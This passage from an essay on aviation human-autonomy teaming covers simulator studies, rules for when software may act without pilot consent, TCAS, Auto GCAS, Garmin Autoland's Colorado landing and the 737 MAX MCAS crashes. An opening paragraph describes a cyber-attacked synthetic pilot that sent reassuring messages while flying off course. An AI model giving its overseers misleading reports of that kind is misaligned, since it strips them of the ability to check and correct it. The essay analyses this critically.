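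Over the missions, the teams got better at handling display failures but worse at handling the pilot's misunderstandings. Few coped well with the cyber-attack. Every team had the same kind of pilot, so the experiment can't show whether a different style of communication would have helped. To discover the attack, the teammates had to compare the pilot's messages with the aircraft's actual course, which shows why a reassuring message from a machine is poor evidence of what the machine is doing.

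The same group used a similar hidden-experimenter method to study trust. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues found that trust was related to team performance. This doesn't show that raising trust would improve performance, because people on a successful team have more reason to trust their teammates.

Most participants in these experiments were students or other members of the public, not professional crews, which is typical of the field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work.

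### Delegating tasks and showing the work

Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa again allowed for professional judgement. Twenty pilots flew a simulator with an automated teammate and a "playbook" much like NASA's. They could call a play from it and modify that play during the flight. The pilots thought the playbook improved their collaboration with the software, and they used it to see what the software was doing and why.

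The pilots were also willing to hand over as many tasks as possible and supervise. Tokadlı and Dorneich, in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming requirements*, report that the pilots didn't expect this to increase their workload much compared with flying alongside a human. This is encouraging, but it is an expectation rather than a measurement. The pilots also wanted the software to take a fuller part in decisions. Some changed their minds about automated copilots during the study but still said they would rather work with a human one.

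A second study by Tokadlı and Dorneich comes closer to isolating a single feature. Forty-four people worked with a software assistant in a simulated Mars station. In one version, the assistant reported through a single panel of text and sound. The other gave the same information and also showed the assistant's actions graphically, in the parts of the display where they took effect. The researchers measured "teammate-likeness", or how much people see a machine as a partner who communicates and depends on them rather than just a tool.

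The graphical version, which showed the assistant's actions, made people more aware of what it was doing and made it seem more like a teammate. People resolved problems faster with the single panel when they had little to do, but were faster with the graphical version when they were busy, apparently because they no longer had to work out what the assistant was doing. An overall average could have hidden both effects. The version that seemed more like a teammate was therefore not always the more useful one.

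For a cockpit, this suggests showing the software's actions where the pilot is already looking, at least during busy periods. A software copilot that changes the selected altitude could announce the new number and also highlight it on the altitude display. The pilot could then check the change even if she missed the announcement.

### Letting the software act first

*Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* describes a study that varied how much an automated pilot did without being asked. A human operator and the automated pilot searched for ships in a flight simulator, where flying over enemy ships could damage the aircraft. In one version, the automated pilot followed a planned route and the human had to intervene to avoid enemy ships. In the other, the automated pilot steered around them by itself.

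When the automation avoided the ships, the aircraft suffered less damage and the teams performed more predictably, but missions took longer. Situation awareness varied with workload and with the complexity of the automation. The result supports letting software act first against a narrow, well-defined danger, much as some Airbus pilots accepted limits they couldn't override.

This result doesn't count against the rule of final authority, because the operators weren't pilots and the version that acted first had a method for avoiding ships that the other version lacked. A fair test would give both versions the same avoidance method and make one of them ask before using it. *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots* (2024), a set of slides on the project, acknowledges that the design limited the comparison. It also reports that participants liked keeping full authority over navigation while the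 automation helped them avoid the danger.

### Language models and single features

Researchers have started to test cockpit assistants based on language models. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) presents a guidance system that adapts to signals of the pilot's mental state, and tests it with novices and experts. Testing both groups is sensible because an explanation that helps a novice may distract an expert. Language models also complicate experiments on crew rules. The wording, length and timing of their messages may vary between flights, which makes it hard to tell whether a pilot responded to the rule or to the phrasing.

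Some recent studies focus on one part of the exchange. In the summer of 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots. According to DLR (2025), the display lists pending cockpit tasks, shows whether the pilot or the assistance systems should do each one, and can assign them automatically. *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation* uses a hidden person to speak for the assistant, compares different levels of communication, and measures the pilots' workload and situation awareness. A hidden person can follow a conversation better than much of the software in earlier studies, so this method can test a style of communication before a machine capable of it exists.

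*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) varies the type of explanation the software gives and measures performance, workload, trust and situation awareness separately. Researchers could study acknowledgement the same way, by giving every pilot the same software and emergencies and changing only whether the software waits for a reply before treating a message as received.

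## What should the machine do when the pilot does not answer or time runs out?

When a pilot does not answer, the software should usually keep asking and leave things as they are, unless the danger will arrive before the pilot responds. In that case, the software can act without an answer, provided that people chose the action in advance and the pilot can still stop it. Several aircraft systems already work roughly this way. Silence alone is weak evidence that a pilot needs rescuing. The only recorded emergency landing by Garmin's Autoland system, in Colorado in December 2025, took place with two conscious pilots on board.

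### Four reasons for silence

The original proofs for the software copilot assumed that the pilot answers every alert. But a pilot who does not answer an alert about a faulty GPS may be busy or unconscious, may not have noticed it, or may disagree with it and see no need to say so.

Pilot incapacitation is rare, but it can kill everyone on board. On 25 October 1999, a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its two pilots stopped answering controllers. According to The Air Current, the aircraft flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart. Its windshields appeared frosted over to the fighter pilots who intercepted it.

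The software has several options when nobody answers. It can repeat the message, which is easy but adds to a busy pilot's workload. It can escalate by using a louder sound, another channel or another person, such as a dispatcher on the ground. It can hold the present state, which is usually safe in level cruise but fatal in a dive. It can make a limited change and report it to the pilot, or it can take over the flight path.

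| Reason for silence | What suits it at first | What suits it when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot is busy | Hold the present state and leave the message on display | Act and report, if the pilot can easily reverse the change |
| The pilot hasn't noticed | Repeat, then escalate | Act and report |
| The pilot disagrees | Hold the present state and ask for a yes or no | Leave the decision alone, unless the crew accepted an exception beforehand |
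| The pilot is incapacitated | Escalate until the other explanations become unlikely | Take over |

In the first few seconds, the software can't tell which row of this table applies, because all four cases look much the same. Disagreement is the most awkward case, since a takeover would reverse a decision the pilot has already made. Designers can reduce this problem by making refusal easy, for example with a single button press, so that a pilot who disagrees has little reason to stay silent.

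### When silence becomes evidence

Small Cirrus propeller aircraft can carry a system that treats a pilot's inactivity as a sign of oxygen starvation. According to Cirrus Design's *Hypoxia Detection and Automatic Descent (Optional)* (2014), part of the flight manual, the system works above 14,900 feet with the autopilot on and monitors whether the pilot presses keys or turns knobs. If the pilot does neither for too long, it displays "ARE YOU ALERT?" The time allowed depends on the altitude and on how long a person can stay usefully conscious there.

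If a minute passes without a response, a caution appears with a double chime. After another minute, the system gives a warning with a continuous tone. If the pilot still hasn't responded a minute later, the autopilot starts down to 14,000 feet, where the pilot is more likely to recover. It holds that altitude for four minutes and then descends to 12,500 feet. The pilot can stop the descent by disconnecting the autopilot. The aircraft keeps its course throughout, which carries some risk in a state like Colorado, where many mountains are higher than 12,500 feet.

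The long sequence makes the pilot's silence far more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software raises 100,000 alerts and the pilot is unconscious in ten of them. If a fifth of conscious pilots need more than five seconds to reply, about 20,000 of them will still be silent after five seconds, and only one silent pilot in 2,000 will be unconscious. After three minutes of increasingly insistent alarms, perhaps one conscious pilot still hasn't touched anything. Ten of the eleven silent pilots are now unconscious, so a takeover is much easier to defend.

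These numbers would be different in an emergency. A crew that has just lost cabin pressure is putting on oxygen masks and working through a checklist, so even healthy pilots are more likely to ignore a prompt. Incapacitation is also more likely. Silence is therefore harder for the software to interpret, and a wait of three minutes may be too long.

### What a five-second wait is worth

Asking for consent gives the pilot a chance to catch the machine's mistakes, but she may also reject good advice, and waiting for her answer delays an action that may be needed. The calculation below weighs these effects using invented numbers.

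An alert is wrong 10% of the time. The pilot catches 80% of the wrong alerts, and each catch prevents 50 units of harm. She also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct alerts, at a cost of 20 units each. Per alert, on average:

> Benefit from catching wrong alerts: 0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4.0
>
> Cost of rejecting correct alerts: 0.90 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9
>
> Net value of asking, before counting the delay: 4.0 − 0.9 = 3.1

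Now suppose the software waits five seconds, and each second of delay does *h* units of harm if the alert is correct. Delay does no harm if the alert is wrong, because the action wasn't needed. The average harm from waiting is therefore 0.90 × 5 × *h*, or 4.5*h*. Asking is worthwhile only if 4.5*h* is less than 3.1, so *h* must be below about 0.69 units per second.

For a sensor change in cruise, with no terrain or traffic nearby, *h* might be 0.01. The five-second wait adds 0.045 units of harm, so asking is clearly worthwhile. The software could wait nearly six minutes before the delay cancelled the benefit of asking. The revised software copilot, which can switch sensors after five seconds, would act far too soon here. Between tall buildings, the same GPS error might do one unit of harm per second, and the software should switch immediately. The right time limit depends on the aircraft's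 location as well as the size of the error.

Terrain ahead needs a different calculation, because the harm doesn't build up steadily. Suppose an aircraft will hit a mountain unless it begins to climb within four seconds. A three-second wait does no harm. If a crash counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a five-second wait leads to an average loss of 900, against a benefit of 3.1. So the software should ask early, while waiting is still harmless, and act at the last moment when the manoeuvre will work.

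The result also depends heavily on how well the pilot checks. If the pilot catches only 30% of wrong alerts, the value of asking falls from 3.1 to 0.6, and waiting becomes a mistake at just 0.14 units of harm per second. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment checked less well under time pressure, so asking for consent tends to be less useful when delay does more harm.

The case for asking the pilot is also weaker when alerts are more reliable. If only 1% of alerts are wrong, the pilot saves 0.4 units by catching the wrong ones and loses 0.99 by refusing correct ones, so asking does more harm than good even when it takes no time. The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.4%. Nobody may know whether a new system's error rate is above or below that, because the emergencies it handles are rare.

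### Advice that the pilot must follow

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, gives advice that pilots must normally follow. Its instructions, such as one to climb, are called resolution advisories (RAs). The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires the pilot to follow an RA immediately, even if a controller has said otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the RA, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the conflict is over. If the controller issues an instruction anyway, the *IFATCA IFALPA joint statement on TCAS*, from the controllers' and pilots' associations, recommends the standard reply "Unable, TCAS RA".

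The pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre, and many do so incorrectly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories using a year of European radar data. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives figures from an earlier edition of this study. Crews responded correctly to 58.7% of advisories and too weakly to 29.8%. In the other 11.5%, they didn't react, reacted excessively or did the opposite. They responded correctly to only 33.7% of instructions to climb or descend.

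The strictest test, a check at eight seconds, was slightly unfair to the pilots because one who responded exactly as the standard assumes would just miss it. The standard assumption is that a pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft at a quarter of the force of gravity. From level flight, reaching the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute then takes another 3.1 seconds. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews frequently flew climb and descend advisories incorrectly even when the advisories lasted longer. This poor compliance matters because correct responses left more vertical distance between the aircraft.

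Silent disagreement seems to be one reason pilots do not follow collision-avoidance advisories. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots in which 15% of advisories were not followed. The main reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong one, and IFATCA and IFALPA warn pilots not to assume that the aircraft outside is the one on the display.

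Airbus offers an autopilot function that flies the advisory. The crew can return to the manual procedure at any time, so this is management by exception. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. Airbus takes this as a sign of confidence, although leaving a system on is also the easiest thing to do in an emergency. A modelling study by SESAR found that automatic responses improve safety significantly if they begin within four seconds. Giving the pilot five seconds to object before the autopilot acts would exceed that limit.

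### Limits and last-second rescues

Flight-envelope protection acts without the pilot's consent because it is meant to prevent commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. The A320 has fixed limits, and the 747-400 gives warnings. Boeing's later fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, instead resist a pilot who approaches the limits but give way if the pilot pushes hard enough. Some light aircraft have a comparable function, which AOPA's *Hands off* describes as an always-on autopilot that intervenes only when the aircraft is leaving its safe limits.

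The Airbus arrangement takes the final say from the pilot only on the narrow question of whether to exceed a flight limit, while the Boeing arrangement lets the pilot exceed it with extra effort. A hard limit like Airbus's better protects a confused pilot. A soft limit like Boeing's is better if the sensors are wrong or if the pilot must exceed the limit to avoid hitting a mountain. The choice depends on which of these situations the designers consider more likely.

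Fighter aircraft use a more drastic system called automatic ground collision avoidance, or Auto GCAS. Flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a reporter's account of the 1998 flight tests, describes two arrowheads that normally appear on the pilot's display five seconds before the system acts. They move together as time runs out, and if they meet, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then hands back control with the words "You got it!"

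The test team originally let pilots override the autopilot completely, because pilots insisted on final authority. Test director Mark Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research institute NLR, said the team changed its mind because a wrong stick movement lasting 0.3 seconds during a pull-up could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during the recovery but let the pilot pull up harder. The pilot can still cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

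This design is a good compromise between authority and safety. It lets the pilot veto the machine deliberately but prevents most accidental vetoes, because a startled pilot is much less likely to press the paddle switch by accident than to move the stick.

The system's three requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is its main purpose, but Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that pilots have to fly low and close to other aircraft, and a system that kept seizing control would make this impossible. Acting late also makes the pilot's silence easier to interpret. In the 1998 tests, pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground, so a pilot who has let that moment pass has probably not seen the danger or can't respond to it.

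Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor called "Two recover" over the radio. Repeating the message more loudly would have been useless, but Auto GCAS levelled the aircraft and saved him.

### The Colorado landing

Emergency Autoland gives software control for much longer than Auto GCAS does. It selects an airport, flies there, lands, stops on the runway and shuts down the engines. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways to start it. A pilot or passenger can press a button, or the system can start by itself after stabilising an erratically flying aircraft or after an emergency descent. In both automatic cases, it first checks for pilot input and takes over if there is none. A UK CAA notice also lists a period of pilot inactivity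 as a trigger.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers aboard. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported three days later that neither pilot had been incapacitated.

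The system nevertheless broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, which the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, had to correct publicly. In its statement, in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the operator said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on while they monitored it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The operator cited their emergency authority as pilots in command and said they were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

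The published accounts don't explain why the takeover began. According to the FAA's general description, Autoland starts after an emergency descent only if the pilot doesn't respond to a check. The pilots may have missed the check, or ignored it because they were busy or wanted the help. Or the King Air's system may work differently from those on the three aircraft types the description covers. The operator says only that both systems engaged as designed when the cabin pressure fell too low.

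The pilots also could not easily correct the false message. Another pilot recorded one of them saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio explained that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The operator called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)". *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*, Garmin's announcement in AviationPros, explains that a single button press cancels Autoland. The pilots therefore kept the final say, but they apparently had no way to tell the system that they were awake and wanted it to keep flying. Similarly, a pilot could acknowledge the 2021 software copilot's warning only by deciding about the sensor.

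The all-or-nothing design is reasonable. Garmin expected frightened passengers to be using Autoland and wanted to keep their hands away from the controls. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told The Air Current that automating every part of a function is generally safer because it leaves less room for misunderstandings between people and machines. Any option added for a conscious pilot is also something a passenger might press. Still, a button that changed "pilot incapacitation" to "pilot monitoring" and released the radio would add little risk, especially if it appeared only after the pilot had shown some sign of knowing how to use it.

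Autoland's safety case also assumed that the crew was incapacitated. Without a working pilot, the chance of a good outcome is so low that even a fairly unreliable landing system is a great improvement. Regulators therefore accepted lower reliability than they require for automatic landing on airliners. Autoland compares much less favourably with two healthy pilots. The flight manual supplement limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The system can't break off a landing and go around, and it doesn't check for closed runways, avoid other traffic or change its route when a controller asks.

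The Colorado pilots' choice may have been reasonable, because they had an unexplained failure in poor conditions and taking over would have added work. But the good result is only weak evidence for their choice, since they might also have landed safely by hand. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system and Colorado was still its only recorded real-world activation. The system has therefore not yet rescued an aircraft whose pilot was unconscious.

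### Automation that acted without telling anyone

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push it back down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the 2018 and 2019 crashes, which killed 346 people, the sensor was faulty and its readings were too high, so MCAS lowered the nose of aircraft that were flying normally.

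MCAS, like Auto GCAS, acted without requiring the pilot's consent. The more important difference is that pilots had no good way to understand what MCAS was doing. *The Evolution of AI on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and Halawi, 2023) notes that the initial training manual didn't describe the system. A pilot can't veto an action quickly without knowing which system is responsible for it.

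The crews did respond. On the Lion Air flight in 2018, the pilots repeatedly brought the nose back up, and MCAS kept pushing it down. A human colleague would have recognised this as disagreement, but each correction stopped MCAS only briefly.

Boeing issued a procedure for this failure after the first crash, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew still couldn't recover in the second. So a documented way to overrule the machine may be too difficult to use in time. According to Miller and colleagues, the revised MCAS depends on both sensors, pilots can override it, and they had to train extensively on it before the aircraft returned to service.

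| System | Can it act without consent? | Can the pilot overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS advisory, flown by hand | No, the pilot flies the manoeuvre | Yes, but the rules require compliance unless it would endanger the aircraft |
| TCAS advisory, flown by the Airbus autopilot | Yes, if the autopilot is on | Yes, by returning to the manual procedure |
| Airbus A320 envelope protection | Yes | Not at the protected limits |
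| Boeing 747-400 envelope warning | No, it only warns | Yes, by ignoring the warning |
| Auto GCAS | Yes, normally after a warning | Yes, with the paddle switch or a hard push, but not by rolling the aircraft |
| Emergency Autoland | Yes, including after an unanswered check | Yes, with one button press |
| Original MCAS | Yes, without notice | Only by a procedure that failed to save the second crew |

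### What people can settle in advance

An airline or regulator can approve an exception before the flight if engineers can measure the danger and everybody knows the right response. For example, the aircraft should climb if a mountain is directly ahead, and descend if a pilot at high altitude has ignored three minutes of alarms. Nearly everyone would probably agree on these actions, so the software needs little judgement to carry them out.

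Switching from a bad sensor to a good one can also be on the list, because the pilot can switch back. Reversibility matters less for Auto GCAS, where the alternative is hitting the ground. In both cases, the software should compare more than one source of information before it acts, and then report what it did. The pilot should be able to stop it with one deliberate movement. The original MCAS would have failed these conditions even though Boeing had decided on its response in advance.

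Choosing where to land with a sick passenger is a poor candidate for an exception. The answer may depend on something the pilot has just heard from the cabin crew, which the software still won't know when time runs out. If the pilot doesn't answer, the software should first find out whether she is well. It has a reason to choose an airport for her only if she is probably incapacitated.

Shively and colleagues suggest that if a pilot leaves the planned route without a plausible explanation, automation might contact air traffic control or the airline's dispatchers and, in extreme cases, take control. A programmer can define how far off the route is too far, but deciding whether an explanation is plausible requires judging the pilot's reasons. A pilot avoiding smoke or a storm might make the same turn as one who intends to crash. Calling somebody on the ground is therefore a sensible automatic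 response, but taking control is much harder to justify in advance.

A system that the pilot can always cancel can't stop a pilot who is determined to crash. Auto GCAS would pull an F-16 away from a mountain, but the pilot could press the paddle switch and fly into it anyway. Removing the switch would prevent this, but it would also leave a well-meaning pilot unable to override the system when the terrain map is wrong.
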